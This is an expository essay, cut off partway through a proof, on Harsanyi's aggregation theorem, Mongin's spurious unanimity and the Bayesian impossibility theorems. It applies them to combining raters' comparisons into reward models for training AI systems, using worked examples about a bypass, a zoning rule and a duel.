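# Harsanyi's aggregation theorem when people disagree about the facts, and what this means for human feedback

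## Harsanyi's theorem and the assumption of shared probabilities

Harsanyi's aggregation theorem is a result in welfare economics about combining the preferences of a group's members into one collective preference. Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, considered people who choose rationally among risky prospects, and a planner who does the same on their behalf. The planner is whatever forms the collective preference, such as a government, a committee or a formula. If the planner goes along with the members whenever they are unanimous, the planner must rank prospects by a weighted sum of the members' utilities. Economists and philosophers have argued ever since about whether this vindicates utilitarianism. A less discussed assumption of the theorem is that everyone assigns the same probabilities to the same events. People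 often assign different probabilities, and developers now train AI systems on the preferences of large groups who disagree about facts as well as values.

Suppose someone asks an AI system whether their village should support a proposed bypass road. One response recommends the road and another recommends against it. The developer asks two raters, people who judge AI responses, which is better. Ines picks the response in favour because she expects the road to bring visitors and wants a livelier village. Paul picks the same response because he expects the road to take traffic away and wants quiet. They disagree about what the road will do and about what would be good, yet they give the same answer. It is not clear that a planner who wants to respect them both should treat this as agreement. Economists call such cases spurious unanimity.

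### States, outcomes and acts

Decision theorists describe a choice like the one about the bypass with three terms. A *state* is one complete way the uncertain facts might turn out, and exactly one state is true. An *outcome* is what results from a choice in a given state, and outcomes are what people care about. An *act* is an option, described by the outcome it yields in each state.

| Act | State 1: the road brings visitors | State 2: the road takes traffic away |
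|---|---|---|
| Build the bypass | livelier village | quieter village |
| Do not build | village as it is now | village as it is now |

If the village does what the AI system recommends, the response in favour is equivalent to the first row and the response against is equivalent to the second.

A person's *belief* is the set of probabilities they assign to the states, and a *utility* is a number that measures how much they want an outcome. The rule of *subjective expected utility* ranks acts by their average utility, weighted by the person's own probabilities. Suppose Ines assigns utility 1 to a livelier village, 0 to the present village and −1 to a quieter one, and probability 0.8 to state 1. Building the road has an expected utility of 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−1) = 0.6 for her, compared with 0 for not building. If her probability for state 1 fell below one half, she would oppose the road, even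 if her view of what makes a good village stayed the same.

Harsanyi worked with lotteries, which are simpler than acts. A *lottery* is a list of possible outcomes and their probabilities, such as an 80% chance of a livelier village and a 20% chance of a quieter one. In the 1940s, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern had shown that if someone's preferences over lotteries satisfy four axioms, we can give each outcome a utility such that the person always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. The axioms are that the person can compare any two lotteries, that the comparisons are transitive, that mixing the same third lottery into two others does not change which is better, and that no outcome is infinitely better or worse than another.

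*Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, 2025) explains where the numbers come from. We choose two outcomes as the ends of a scale, then find the odds at which the person is indifferent between a given outcome for sure and a gamble between the ends. On Ines's scale the present village sits at 0 because she is indifferent between keeping it and a fair coin toss between a livelier village and a quieter one. If she were instead indifferent when the chance of the livelier village was one in four, the present village would score −0.5. The zero and the unit of the scale are arbitrary, as they are for temperature.

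### The theorem and why it holds

Mongin and Pivato (2018), in *Social Evaluation under Risk and Uncertainty*, state the core version of the theorem with three premises. Each individual's preferences over lotteries satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. The planner's preferences over the same lotteries satisfy them too. And the planner respects *Pareto indifference*: if every individual is indifferent between two lotteries, so is the planner. Now take any expected-utility functions U₁, …, Uₙ for the individuals and W for the planner. There are constants a₁, …, aₙ and b such that, for every lottery p,

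W(p) = a₁U₁(p) + … + aₙUₙ(p) + b.

The proof uses the fact that expected utility is linear in probabilities. By Pareto indifference, if each individual gets the same utility from two lotteries, the planner must value those lotteries equally. So W depends only on the list of individual utilities, and W = f(U₁, …, Uₙ) for some function f. If a fair coin decides between two lotteries p and q, each individual's utility for this mixture is the average of their utilities for p and q, and the planner's value for it is the average of W(p) and W(q). Therefore the value of f at the average of two lists is the average of its values at those lists. The same holds for any other odds, with weighted averages, so f must be a weighted sum of the individual utilities plus a constant.

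Gustafsson and Kowalczyk illustrate the same idea with fruit. Ann likes apples, Bob likes strawberries, and both dislike coconuts. In one prospect, a coin flip decides whether both get the fruit they like or both get coconuts. In another, heads gives Ann an apple and Bob a coconut, while tails gives Ann a coconut and Bob a strawberry. Both prospects give Ann an even chance of an apple and Bob an even chance of a strawberry, so both people are indifferent, and the planner must be as well. If the planner assigns zero value to both getting coconuts, then giving both the fruit they like is worth exactly as much as pleasing Ann alone plus pleasing Bob alone. The planner therefore can't assign extra value to the two doing equally well, so a planner who cares about equality of outcomes may well want to reject the premise that the planner must share their indifference.

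Coulhon and Mongin (1989) pointed out a fault in Harsanyi's proof, but the theorem is sound. De Meyer and Mongin (1995) gave a short general proof in *A note on affine aggregation*. Their proof also shows the converse, that any planner who uses a weighted sum satisfies Pareto indifference.

The theorem does not fix the weights, which need not be equal. Peitler and Schlag (2024), in *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation*, needed further axioms to get a unique rule. Their rule rescales each person's utility to run from 0 for the worst alternative to 1 for the best, then adds the results. The theorem also does not show that the utilities it adds up are amounts of welfare, an objection Amartya Sen pressed against Harsanyi for years. If U represents someone's preferences over lotteries, then so does the cube of U, since both put the lotteries in the same order, though only U has the convenient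 expected-utility form. Mongin and Pivato take a middle position that seems right to me as a matter of logic. They hold that the objection shows Harsanyi needs an extra assumption to link utility with welfare, but leaves open whether that assumption is true.

### Forms of the Pareto principle

The signs of the weights depend on how strong a Pareto condition the planner must satisfy. Under Pareto indifference alone, some weights can be negative. Kurata and Nakamura (2026), in *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk*, explain that this condition allows the planner's preference to be the opposite of everyone else's. For example, a planner who reversed every preference of a one-person society would still satisfy the condition, because the planner would be indifferent whenever that person was. Stronger conditions rule this out.

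| Condition | What it requires of the planner | Weights that represent the planner |
|---|---|---|
| Pareto indifference | If everyone is indifferent between x and y, be indifferent too | Any sign |
| Weak Pareto | If everyone prefers x to y, prefer x | None negative and at least one positive, provided that everyone agrees on the ranking of some pair |
| Strong Pareto | Satisfy Pareto indifference, and also prefer x if someone prefers x to y and nobody prefers y to x | All positive |

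De Meyer and Mongin's counterexample shows why weak Pareto needs the proviso. It has two people, one of whom is indifferent to everything. They never share a strict preference, so weak Pareto never applies, and the planner can always prefer the opposite of what the person who isn't indifferent prefers. Harsanyi used the indifference form and suggested the strong form in a footnote. Below, "the Pareto principle" without an adjective means weak Pareto, extended from lotteries to acts. It requires the planner to prefer one act to another if every individual does.

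### Where shared probabilities enter

The odds are part of a lottery's definition, so an 80% chance of a livelier village is an 80% chance for Ines, for Paul and for the planner. Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004) point out in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes* that Harsanyi's use of lotteries therefore assumes that people agree on probabilities and can differ only in their tastes. They find this restrictive, since much real disagreement is about how to reach goals that nearly everyone shares, such as peace and prosperity.

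In the fruit example, Ann and Bob are both indifferent because they agree that the coin is fair. If Bob suspects that it favours tails, he prefers the prospect that gives him his strawberry on tails, and the argument for adding up their utilities cannot start. Using a coin that both consider fair would repair the argument, but no similar fix is available when people disagree about what a bypass will do to a village.

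Economists speak of *risk* when the probabilities are given, as in roulette, and of *uncertainty* when they are not, as in a horse race. The standard theory for uncertainty is Leonard Savage's, from 1954, in which people compare acts without being given probabilities. If a person's preferences over acts satisfy Savage's seven axioms, then the person ranks acts by subjective expected utility, and the preferences reveal both a utility function and a single belief. The axioms don't require different people to have the same belief. Ines can think the road has a 0.8 probability of bringing visitors while Paul thinks it has a 0.2 probability, and both are rational by Savage's standard.

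When beliefs do match, Harsanyi's result carries over to acts. Let *I* and *P* stand for Ines's and Paul's utilities, let their weights be a and c, and let both assign probability q to state 1. The weighted sum of their expected utilities for building is

a[q·*I*(livelier) + (1 − q)·*I*(quieter)] + c[q·*P*(livelier) + (1 − q)·*P*(quieter)],

which rearranges to

q[a·*I*(livelier) + c·*P*(livelier)] + (1 − q)[a·*I*(quieter) + c·*P*(quieter)].

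The second line is an expected utility with belief q and utility a·*I* + c·*P*, so the planner behaves like a rational individual in Savage's sense. With 0.8 in Ines's bracket and 0.2 in Paul's, there is no common q to factor out. Hylland and Zeckhauser in 1979 and Mongin in 1995 proved that this problem is general.

Other assumptions of the theorem are much easier to drop. McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas (2019), in *Aggregation for potentially infinite populations without continuity or completeness*, proved a version for infinitely many people, including some who cannot compare every pair of options and some who regard certain goods as infinitely more valuable than others. But they warn that allowing for subjective uncertainty is likely to bring back impossibility results.

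### From raters' comparisons to a reward model

Developers also face an aggregation problem when they train a language model on human feedback. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes the usual procedure. The developer shows raters a prompt with two responses and records which one they prefer, since comparing responses is easier than writing an ideal one. In an example from PRISM, a public dataset of such comparisons, someone asks who the South African president is. One response names Jacob Zuma. The other, which the rater prefers, names Cyril Ramaphosa and adds that political positions can change.

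The developer then fits a *reward model*, which gives each response to a prompt a single score r. The standard link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that a rater prefers response y to response z is

1 / (1 + e^−(r(y) − r(z))).

Equal scores mean an even chance, and a lead of one point means a chance of about 73%. The developer picks the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. If three quarters of the raters prefer y, a model free to fit that pair exactly puts y ahead by about 1.1 points. Only the gaps between scores matter, because adding the same amount to all of them changes no prediction. Finally, the developer trains the language model to produce responses that score highly, with a penalty for moving too far from its earlier behaviour. If the penalty is light, small gaps have large effects. With a penalty weight of 0.1, a lead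 of half a point multiplies the odds of y against z by about 150 in the ideal solution.

This literature uses Harsanyi's theorem to justify aiming for the average utility of the population. *The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) cites it for that purpose, then shows that the usual fitting procedure can miss the target even without factual disagreement. In its example, 70% of users slightly prefer one option, by 1 unit of utility, and the other 30% strongly prefer the alternative. If the strong preference is worth 10 units, the average utility of the first option is 0.7 − 3 = −2.3 relative to the alternative. But the minority can do no more than choose the alternative nearly every time, so the first option wins about 51% of the comparisons and the fitted model ranks it higher.

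The Bradley–Terry model gives each response one score for all raters and treats disagreement between them as noise. It has no term for a rater's probabilities. We can't tell from the PRISM comparison whether the rater knew who held the office or simply liked the more careful answer. When Ines and Paul both choose the response in favour of the bypass, each choice raises its score by the same amount.

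## Unanimous preferences that rest on opposite beliefs and values

The French economist and philosopher Philippe Mongin coined the term *spurious unanimity* for agreement like Ines and Paul's over the bypass (Baccelli and Pivato 2020, *Philippe Mongin (1950-2020)*). A unanimous preference is spurious when the people who share it have different reasons for it (Mongin 2015, *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*). Mongin wrote the paper in 1997, and it influenced other economists well before a journal published it, online in 2015 and in print in 2016.

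Under subjective expected utility theory, only a person's probabilities and utilities can justify their preference between acts. Two people can therefore prefer the same act while disagreeing about the facts, about values, or about both. Disagreement about both is the central case, because the differences in belief and in value can offset each other and produce the same preference. Mongin assumes that everyone is rational and could explain their choice if asked.

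### The bridge and the duel

Mongin's example is a bridge between two countries. One is poor and peaceful, and lives on old crafts and farming that does little harm to the environment. Its neighbour has modernised fast, at the expense of its traditions and its environment. Some people in the poor country expect the bridge to bring a flood of the neighbour's goods, people and techniques, and welcome this because they consider the old way of life backward. Everyone else expects the neighbour's businesses to ignore such a small country, so that the bridge will bring a little convenience and leave the old way of life alone, which is what they want. An international organisation will pay for the bridge if the people of the poor country agree to it. They do, but Mongin holds that the organisation should not base its case for funding on their agreement.

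We can write the same structure in general terms. Take an event E and two outcomes, c and c′. Act a yields c if E happens and c′ if it doesn't, and act b swaps the two outcomes. For a person with probability P(E) and utility function U, the expected utility of a minus that of b is

P(E)U(c) + (1 − P(E))U(c′) − P(E)U(c′) − (1 − P(E))U(c) = (2P(E) − 1)(U(c) − U(c′)).

The factor 2P(E) − 1 depends only on belief, and is positive if the person thinks E more likely than not. The factor U(c) − U(c′) depends only on values, and is positive if the person prefers c. Their product is positive if both factors are positive or both are negative, so someone who expects E and wants c prefers a, and so does someone who expects E not to happen and wants c′. If a is chosen, one of them will get the outcome they like less whether or not E happens, and would have done better under b.

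Gilboa and colleagues give a starker case, in which two gentlemen agree to fight a duel at dawn. Each assigns utility 1 to winning, 0 to not fighting and −5 to losing, which is fatal. Each is at least 85% sure that he will win, so each expects to gain at least 0.85 × 1 + 0.15 × (−5) = 0.1 from fighting. A man with these utilities wants the duel only if he thinks his chance of winning is above five sixths. The two men's chances add to one, so if they shared the same belief, at least one of them would back out. If the planner gives their utilities equal weight, the duel is worth (1 − 5)/2 = −2 whoever wins, compared with 0 for no duel. Gilboa and colleagues conclude only that society shouldn't use the men's agreement to justify a duel, not that it should stop one.

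### A zoning question with two raters

Suppose someone asks an AI system whether their town should adopt a new zoning rule. Response a advises supporting the rule and response b advises opposing it. Let E be the event that the rule reduces construction. If E is false, the rule increases construction, perhaps because developers find it easier to work with. Assume that the town follows the advice and that only the amount of construction matters.

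| Response | E: the rule cuts building | Not E: the rule increases building |
|---|---|---|
| a: support the rule | less building | more building |
| b: oppose the rule | more building | less building |

Rater 1 thinks E is very likely and wants less building. Rater 2 thinks E is unlikely and wants more building, and feels more strongly about it.

| | Probability of E | Value of less building over more | Gain from a over b |
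|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 |
| Rater 2 | 0.3 | −2 | −0.4 × (−2) = 0.8 |
| Planner using the averages | 0.6 | −0.5 | 0.2 × (−0.5) = −0.1 |

Both raters prefer a by 0.8, so a planner who averages their gains does too. But a planner who averages their beliefs and their values separately before comparing the responses prefers b by 0.1. The results differ because the average of two products is not generally the product of two averages. Here the rater who expects less building is also the one who wants it, and this correlation between beliefs and values produces the agreement.

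The figure of −0.1 depends on the assumption that the raters' utilities are on a common scale, so that rater 2 cares twice as much as rater 1. We cannot establish this from their choices, because the unit of each person's utility is arbitrary. If we halve rater 2's numbers, the average value becomes 0 and the planner is indifferent. If we keep the numbers but give rater 1's values more than two thirds of the weight, the planner prefers a again. The example therefore shows that reasonable-looking averages can overturn a unanimous preference, but not that b is the better response.

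Gilboa and colleagues credit this reversal to the decision theorist Howard Raiffa, who described it in a 1968 textbook. In his example, a decision maker asks a panel of experts how likely various scenarios are and how desirable the outcomes would be. Every expert may prefer one act even though another has higher expected utility when calculated from their average probabilities and utilities. Raiffa thought it right to follow the averages. Metschl's *Agents in Discord* gives a version with numbers, in which Alice assigns probabilities 0.2 and 0.8 to two states and Bob assigns 0.7 and 0.3.

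| Utility | State 1 | State 2 | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice: x | 10 | 3 | 4.4 |
| Alice: y | 1 | 6 | 5.0 |
| Bob: x | 2 | 9 | 4.1 |
| Bob: y | 9 | 2 | 6.9 |
| Average: x | 6 | 6 | 6.0 |
| Average: y | 5 | 4 | 4.45 |

Alice and Bob both prefer y, but x has the higher average utility in each state. As with the duel, the planner can disagree with both of them without taking any view of the facts. The zoning planner does have to take a view, because that planner prefers b only because the average probability of E is above one half.

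### How easily such cases arise

Mongin argues that such cases become numerous as soon as beliefs differ. If two people disagree, however slightly, about the probability of an event, and they rank some pair of outcomes in opposite ways, then there are acts on which they spuriously agree.

The construction with swapped outcomes requires only an event that one person thinks more likely than not and the other thinks less likely than not. Suppose one person gives rain a probability of 0.9 and the other gives it 0.8. Rain itself doesn't meet the requirement, because both think it more likely than not. But take a spinner that both consider fair and unrelated to the weather, and let E be the event that it rains and the spinner stops in a region covering 60% of the dial. E has a probability of 0.54 for the first person and 0.48 for the second, so it meets the requirement. We can always divide events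 in this way, because Savage's axioms imply that any event with positive probability divides into parts of any relative size.

This proves that infinitely many such acts exist. It doesn't show how often people face one, since most of these acts are never offered to anyone. The gains can also be tiny when beliefs are close. Whether two responses from an AI system form such a pair is an empirical question. Mongin also suspected that other theories of choice would face the same problem if they treat beliefs and desires as independent reasons for acting. Later work supports this suspicion. Some theories let a person hold a set of probability distributions instead of just one, and *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025) derives an impossibility for such people even when they all hold the same set.

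### Mongin's argument from reasons

Mongin's case against treating spurious unanimity as binding has three premises:

1. The planner needs reasons for ranking one option above another.
2. The bare fact that people prefer an option is not a reason for the planner to rank it higher.
3. The planner can draw reasons only from the individuals' preferences and from the individuals' own reasons for them.

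If bare preferences don't count, the planner can consider only the individuals' reasons. In a case of spurious unanimity those reasons conflict, and the premises don't determine how to settle the conflict. So the planner is not obliged to adopt the shared preference or to reject it, and may come to share it after judging the matter. Unlike the impossibility theorems that Mongin and others proved, this argument does not assume that the planner maximises expected utility.

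Few people would deny that a planner needs reasons. Restricting the planner to the individuals' own reasons is more controversial, but dropping that restriction doesn't help the Pareto principle. Suppose the zoning planner could look up the facts. If the rule does cut building, b is better by 0.5 on the raters' average values, and if it increases building, a is better by 0.5. Either way, the planner decides on the facts and the values, and the raters' agreement plays no part in the decision.

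The question is whether bare preferences are reasons. Mongin thinks they look like reasons only when we confuse them with something else. If a preference is a taste, it has little authority even over its owner, since preferring books to gymnastics doesn't show that one should skip the exercise. If it is a sign of welfare, it is an unreliable one, since a smoker may prefer to continue although stopping would be better overall. If it is a vote, its authority comes from democracy, which can make a choice legitimate even when voters prefer another. For example, people may vote tactically and unanimously elect a candidate whom some of them like least.

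Even though both raters prefer a, b is the better response if rater 1 is right about what the rule will do and rater 2 is right that the town needs more homes. A defender of the raters' agreement could reply that the planner doesn't need to settle the conflict, because a is better given either rater's beliefs and values. But the planner can't assume that either rater is right about both.

Mongin extends the argument to choices without uncertainty, where it seems much weaker. Suppose everyone knows the bridge will end the traditional way of life and make poor people's lives more convenient. One group, which he calls the cynics, wants the old ways gone but would rather the poor stayed poor, because better-off people make more political demands. The sentimentalists want the convenience and regret the loss of tradition. Each group thinks the effect it likes outweighs the effect it dislikes, so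 both support the bridge. Mongin holds that their agreement is spurious here too.

But nobody in this version has a mistaken expectation, and nobody will regret the bridge. If each group gains on balance, any positively weighted sum of their utilities favours building it, so a planner who adds up utilities never has to overrule them. The argument would also cast doubt on ordinary trade. When someone sells a horse, the buyer prefers the horse to the money and the seller prefers the money, yet hardly anyone would call their agreement spurious. Differing reasons alone are therefore a poor test. The bypass, the duel and the zoning rule are more troubling because conflicting beliefs hide a conflict of interest. Whatever the facts turn out to be, one party has agreed to something that goes against their own values.

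### Consent and mutually agreed trades

The Pareto principle is still widely accepted in economics, as *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?* (2025) acknowledges before proving a new impossibility. Part of the principle's appeal is that overriding what everybody wants seems to show contempt for their choices, as when a planner rejects a bypass that every villager voted for.

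Consent can make a decision legitimate without showing that it is good. *Robust Voting under Uncertainty* (2025) describes a group that must decide how to vote on an amendment. Some members support the amendment and the rest oppose it, and each camp believes that more than two thirds of the group is on its side. Both camps therefore welcome a two-thirds majority rule, since each expects it to deliver the result they want. The group has every right to adopt the rule, but everyone's expectation of winning is a bad reason for an adviser to recommend it, since at least one camp must be wrong.

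The same distinction applies to trade. Economists often argue that a new market is good for society because everyone prefers having it. Mongin thinks this preference alone doesn't prove that the market is good, and Baccelli and Pivato say his work calls into question using the Pareto principle to evaluate financial markets before anyone knows how things will turn out. Suppose two investors bet $100 against each other on whether a share price will rise, and each is 70% sure of winning. Each expects to gain $40, though the bet only moves money from one to the other. If the price is in fact equally likely to rise or fall, and both dislike risk, both would be better off without the bet. Swapping an apple for a strawberry is different, because both people can be right that they will enjoy the result.

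The case for letting the investors bet is still strong. They know their own business, and a planner who stops them must be confident of knowing better. But Harsanyi's planner has to rank the options, and the Pareto principle would require ranking the bet above no bet, which the case for permitting it doesn't justify.

### Levi's test and its instability

In 1989 Teddy Seidenfeld, Joseph Kadane and Mark Schervish showed how little room for compromise remains if two people with different beliefs and values must respect every preference they share. The philosopher Isaac Levi replied that he and his critics disagreed about how far beliefs and value judgements can be separated. As Metschl reports it, Levi proposed respecting only *robust* agreement. Each person keeps their own utilities but evaluates the options again with everyone else's probabilities. The planner must respect a shared preference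 if everyone still holds it after every such exchange. In *Robust Social Decisions* (2016), Danan, Gajdos and colleagues developed a related principle for people whose beliefs may be imprecise.

The duel fails Levi's test, since neither man would fight if he accepted his opponent's estimate. The zoning example fails it too:

| Gain from a over b | Rater 1's values (1) | Rater 2's values (−2) |
|---|---|---|
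| Rater 1's belief (0.9) | 0.8 | −1.6 |
| Rater 2's belief (0.3) | −0.4 | 0.8 |

The raters agree only when each rater's values are paired with that rater's own belief. The average of all four cells is −0.1, the same result the planner got by averaging beliefs and values separately. The two match because averaging over every combination removes the correlation between beliefs and values.

Metschl worries that the test may leave no shared preferences for the planner to respect. Another worry is that people who fully understand that they disagree about both facts and values may still insist on their common choice. It is unclear why they should accept an evaluation based on probabilities they are convinced are false.

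Hild (2001), in *The Instability of Robust Aggregation*, raises the deeper objection that the line between belief and value depends on how finely we describe a decision. In Hild's example, a board of directors is considering a factory in Europe. In a coarse description, a director values having the factory. In a finer one, that value depends on what the director expects the euro to do against the dollar. Hild proves that under Levi's test, describing the same decision in more detail can reverse the group's choice, and that under some conditions the reversals never stop. The only rules of this kind that avoid the problem combine people's actual expected utilities and ignore those that pair one person's beliefs with another's values.

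We can produce such a reversal in the zoning example. Suppose both raters care only about rents and value low rents over high rents by 2.5. Rater 1 thinks there is a 70% chance that less building would keep rents low, because new flats might attract richer tenants, and a 30% chance that more building would. Rater 2's probabilities are 10% and 90%. The value of less building over more is then (0.7 − 0.3) × 2.5 = 1 for rater 1 and (0.1 − 0.9) × 2.5 = −2 for rater 2. These are the same numbers as before, but the apparent difference in values is now a second disagreement about facts.

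Response a leads to low rents if the rule cuts building and less building keeps rents low, or if the rule increases building and more building keeps rents low. If each rater treats the two questions as independent, the probability of low rents is

- 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.66 for rater 1, and
- 0.3 × 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.66 for rater 2.

They now agree on what they want and on how likely a is to achieve it. The agreement passes Levi's test, and a planner who averages their probabilities of low rents prefers a by (2 × 0.66 − 1) × 2.5 = 0.8. But a planner who averages their answers to each factual question separately gets 0.6 and 0.4. The probability of low rents is then 0.48, and the planner again prefers b by 0.1.

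This is a serious difficulty for anyone who wants to sort agreements into genuine and spurious. Mongin himself found a similar point powerful. Some economists accept the Pareto principle for outcomes and reject it for uncertain prospects, but every outcome leads to further uncertain consequences, so none is final. But Hild's result doesn't show that every agreement deserves respect. In the duel, no plausible finer description would remove the conflict between two men who each want to survive at the other's expense.

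### Shared self-interest and shared responsibility

The refined zoning example has the same structure as a problem in Nehring's *The (Im)Possibility of a Paretian Rational* (2005). Two people share equally in an investment that pays back ten times its cost if two independent events both occur, and nothing otherwise. The investment is worth making if the chance of success exceeds 10%.

| | First event | Second event | Both | Decision |
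|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 | don't invest |
| Person 2 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.09 | don't invest |
| Average of each event | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | invest |

Their values are identical, so this is not spurious unanimity of the kind in the duel. They reach the same conclusion from different beliefs. Nehring assumes they have already talked everything through, so neither has information the other lacks.

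Nehring thinks the right answer depends on how the people are related to the decision. If the money is theirs, the planner should respect their refusal. One defence is that reasonable people can hold different beliefs, so their disagreement isn't evidence that anyone has reasoned badly. Another is that people have a right to make their own mistakes in matters that concern only themselves. Imposing the 25% estimate would mean telling both of them that they ought to believe something neither believes.

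Now suppose that the same two people are trustees managing a child's money. They have no legitimate stake in the result and no right to make mistakes with the money, and their opinions matter only as information about what would be best for the child. Nehring argues that the trustees may rightly invest, although each thinks it a bad investment. He acknowledges the odd consequence that a single trustee with either person's beliefs should refuse, while two trustees, one with each person's beliefs, should invest. Nehring's explanation is that the group has its own belief, which summarises its members' judgements but is not the belief of any one member.

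The trustees' choice depends on averaging their probabilities event by event, and other ways of combining them would preserve the 9%. But there is reason to doubt their agreement whichever method is used. In *Confidence, aggregation and decision*, Hill (2026) uses the same numbers for two central bankers, one an expert on the labour market and the other on property. Both put the chance that a rise in interest rates will do limited harm in both sectors at 9%, but if the committee trusted each on their own subject, it would reach a much higher figure. Mongin had made a related point with an urn example, in which the probability people agree on is wrong because each has seen only part of the evidence.

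Metschl sees the contrast between stakeholders and advisers differently. Society can form its own view of a duel, but Raiffa's decision maker knows only what the experts report and so may have less reason to reject their unanimous advice. Nehring's position seems stronger, because the decision maker has the experts' probabilities and utilities as well as their recommendations, and can see that the recommendations agree by accident.

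If the two zoning raters live in the town, the outcome affects them, and they have some claim to have their choice respected even if it rests on a mistake. If a developer pays them to judge answers for strangers, they are closer to trustees, and their shared choice of option a is only evidence of what would help the person asking. Many developers want raters to provide both sound judgement about the answer and a fair sample of what the public values. Nehring left open how to treat such mixed cases, in which people share a responsibility but their own interests also legitimately count.

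## The impossibility theorems of Hylland and Zeckhauser and of Mongin

The zoning planner averaged the raters' beliefs and values separately, then rejected the response that both raters preferred. A cleverer formula than the simple average would not have helped. Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979), in *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making*, started from the standard account of a rational individual, who forms beliefs and values independently of each other and then picks the act with the highest expected utility. A group that worked in the same way would need a procedure for turning its members' beliefs and values into its own. They placed three conditions on the procedure:

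- *Separation.* The group's belief depends only on the members' beliefs, and its values depend only on the members' values.
- *Unanimity about beliefs.* If all the members hold the same belief, so does the group.
- *Pareto optimality.* The group never chooses an act if every member would prefer another available one.

They proved that only a dictatorial way of combining beliefs meets all three, meaning that one member's probabilities always become the group's, whatever the others think.

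Separation seems sensible. A town's forecast of a zoning rule's effects can depend on how likely each resident thinks those effects are, but it shouldn't change because one resident starts to want a house.

### Why a compromise between two beliefs fails

Rater 1 gives E, the event that the rule cuts building, a probability of 0.9, and rater 2 gives it 0.3. Suppose the procedure combines these into 0.6. Separation requires it to do so whatever the raters want, so we can let them keep their earlier values. The value of less building minus the value of more is 1 for rater 1 and −2 for rater 2. We leave this difference open for the planner and call it v.

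Response a leads to less building if E is true and more building if it isn't. The alternative is a gamble on a fair spinner, which leads to less building if the spinner stops in a red region and more building otherwise. If the red region covers a share t of the dial, the expected gain from choosing a over the gamble is P(E) − t, multiplied by the value of less building minus the value of more building.

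| Red region | Rater 1's gain from a | Rater 2's gain from a | Planner's gain from a |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.4 × 1 = 0.4 | −0.2 × (−2) = 0.4 | 0.1v |
| 70% | 0.2 × 1 = 0.2 | −0.4 × (−2) = 0.8 | −0.1v |

Both raters prefer a in both rows. The planner must want less building to agree with them when red covers half the dial, but more building to agree with them when it covers 70%. The same conflict arises if the planner's probability is anywhere strictly between 0.3 and 0.9, because we can make red's share of the dial slightly smaller than that probability and then slightly larger.

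A belief outside the raters' range fails too, as long as the raters agree that some outcome is better than another. Add a third outcome, an expensive lawsuit that leaves building as it is, and suppose both raters consider it worse than more building by 1. Suppose also that the planner's probability for E is 0.95. Compare a gamble that gives more building if E is true and a lawsuit if not with one that gives more building with a 92% chance and a lawsuit otherwise. Both raters prefer the 92% chance, since neither thinks E that likely. The planner must also prefer more building to a lawsuit, and so prefers the gamble on E, contrary to both raters. A probability below 0.3 leads to a similar conflict, so the planner must assign E a probability of exactly 0.3 or 0.9.

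A planner who chooses 0.9 must also adopt rater 1's values. With 0.9, the comparison with the half-red spinner requires v to be positive, and the same reasoning applies to every other pair of outcomes that the raters rank in opposite ways. The planner therefore can't combine rater 1's forecast with rater 2's view of what the town needs.

### One group or every possible group

Hylland and Zeckhauser's procedure has to work for every combination of beliefs and values the members might have, which economists call a *profile*. Brandl (2020), in *Belief-Averaging and Relative Utilitarianism*, distinguishes multi-profile results, whose axioms connect the group's preferences across profiles, from single-profile results, which consider one profile in isolation. Separation is a multi-profile condition because it requires the group's belief to stay the same when only the members' values change.

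Single-profile theorems answer the objection that a planner serves the people who exist and doesn't need a rule for everyone who might have existed. Seidenfeld, Kadane and Schervish proved one for two people in 1989, and Mongin (1995), in *Consistent Bayesian Aggregation*, extended the analysis to larger groups. They took the members' preferences as given and, without assuming separation, looked for any planner who maximises subjective expected utility and satisfies a Pareto condition.

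Mongin's 1995 paper uses Savage's theory, in which events can be divided into ever smaller parts. His 1998 paper, *The Paradox of the Bayesian Experts*, derives parallel results in the framework of Francis Anscombe and Robert Aumann, which needs only finitely many states but lets an act yield a lottery in each state. That paper's example is an insurer who consults a panel of experts about a new policy. The insurer doesn't know how to elicit their probabilities, so can only ask which versions of the policy they prefer, much as a developer asks raters which response they prefer.

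The word "dictator" has a weaker meaning in a single-profile theorem than in Kenneth Arrow's theorem about voting. Arrow's dictator gets their way however anyone's preferences change. Mongin's dictator is someone whose preferences the planner must share in the given profile, and it could be someone else in another profile. Dietrich (2021), in *Fully Bayesian Aggregation*, adds that a fixed profile cannot be used to study how a group should respond when its members learn something and change their minds.

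### A proof for two people

Let p₁ and p₂ be two people's beliefs and u₁ and u₂ their utility functions, and let p₀ and u₀ be the planner's. Assume that each of the three prefers some outcomes to others, that the two people's beliefs differ, and that neither person's utility function is a rescaled version of the other's, even with the sign reversed. Choose one reference outcome and set all three utilities to 0 there.

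If a coin toss decides between two acts, each person's expected utility is the average of their expected utilities from the two acts, so the argument for Harsanyi's theorem still applies. Under Pareto indifference, the planner's expected utility must be a₁ times the first person's plus a₂ times the second's, for some constants a₁ and a₂. The sum has no constant term because everyone's expected utility is 0 if the reference outcome occurs in every state.

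Now take an act that yields outcome x in state s and the reference outcome in every other state. Its expected utility for the first person is p₁(s)u₁(x), and similarly for the others. Therefore, for every state s and every outcome x,

p₀(s)u₀(x) = a₁p₁(s)u₁(x) + a₂p₂(s)u₂(x).

We can write each side as a table with a row for each state and a column for each outcome. On the left, every row is a multiple of the same list of utilities. Mathematicians say that such a table has *rank one*. In a table of rank one, if we pick any two rows and any two columns, the four entries where they cross satisfy

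(top left × bottom right) − (top right × bottom left) = 0.

For the right-hand side, with states s and t and outcomes x and y, the same difference works out to

a₁a₂ × [p₁(s)p₂(t) − p₁(t)p₂(s)] × [u₁(x)u₂(y) − u₁(y)u₂(x)].

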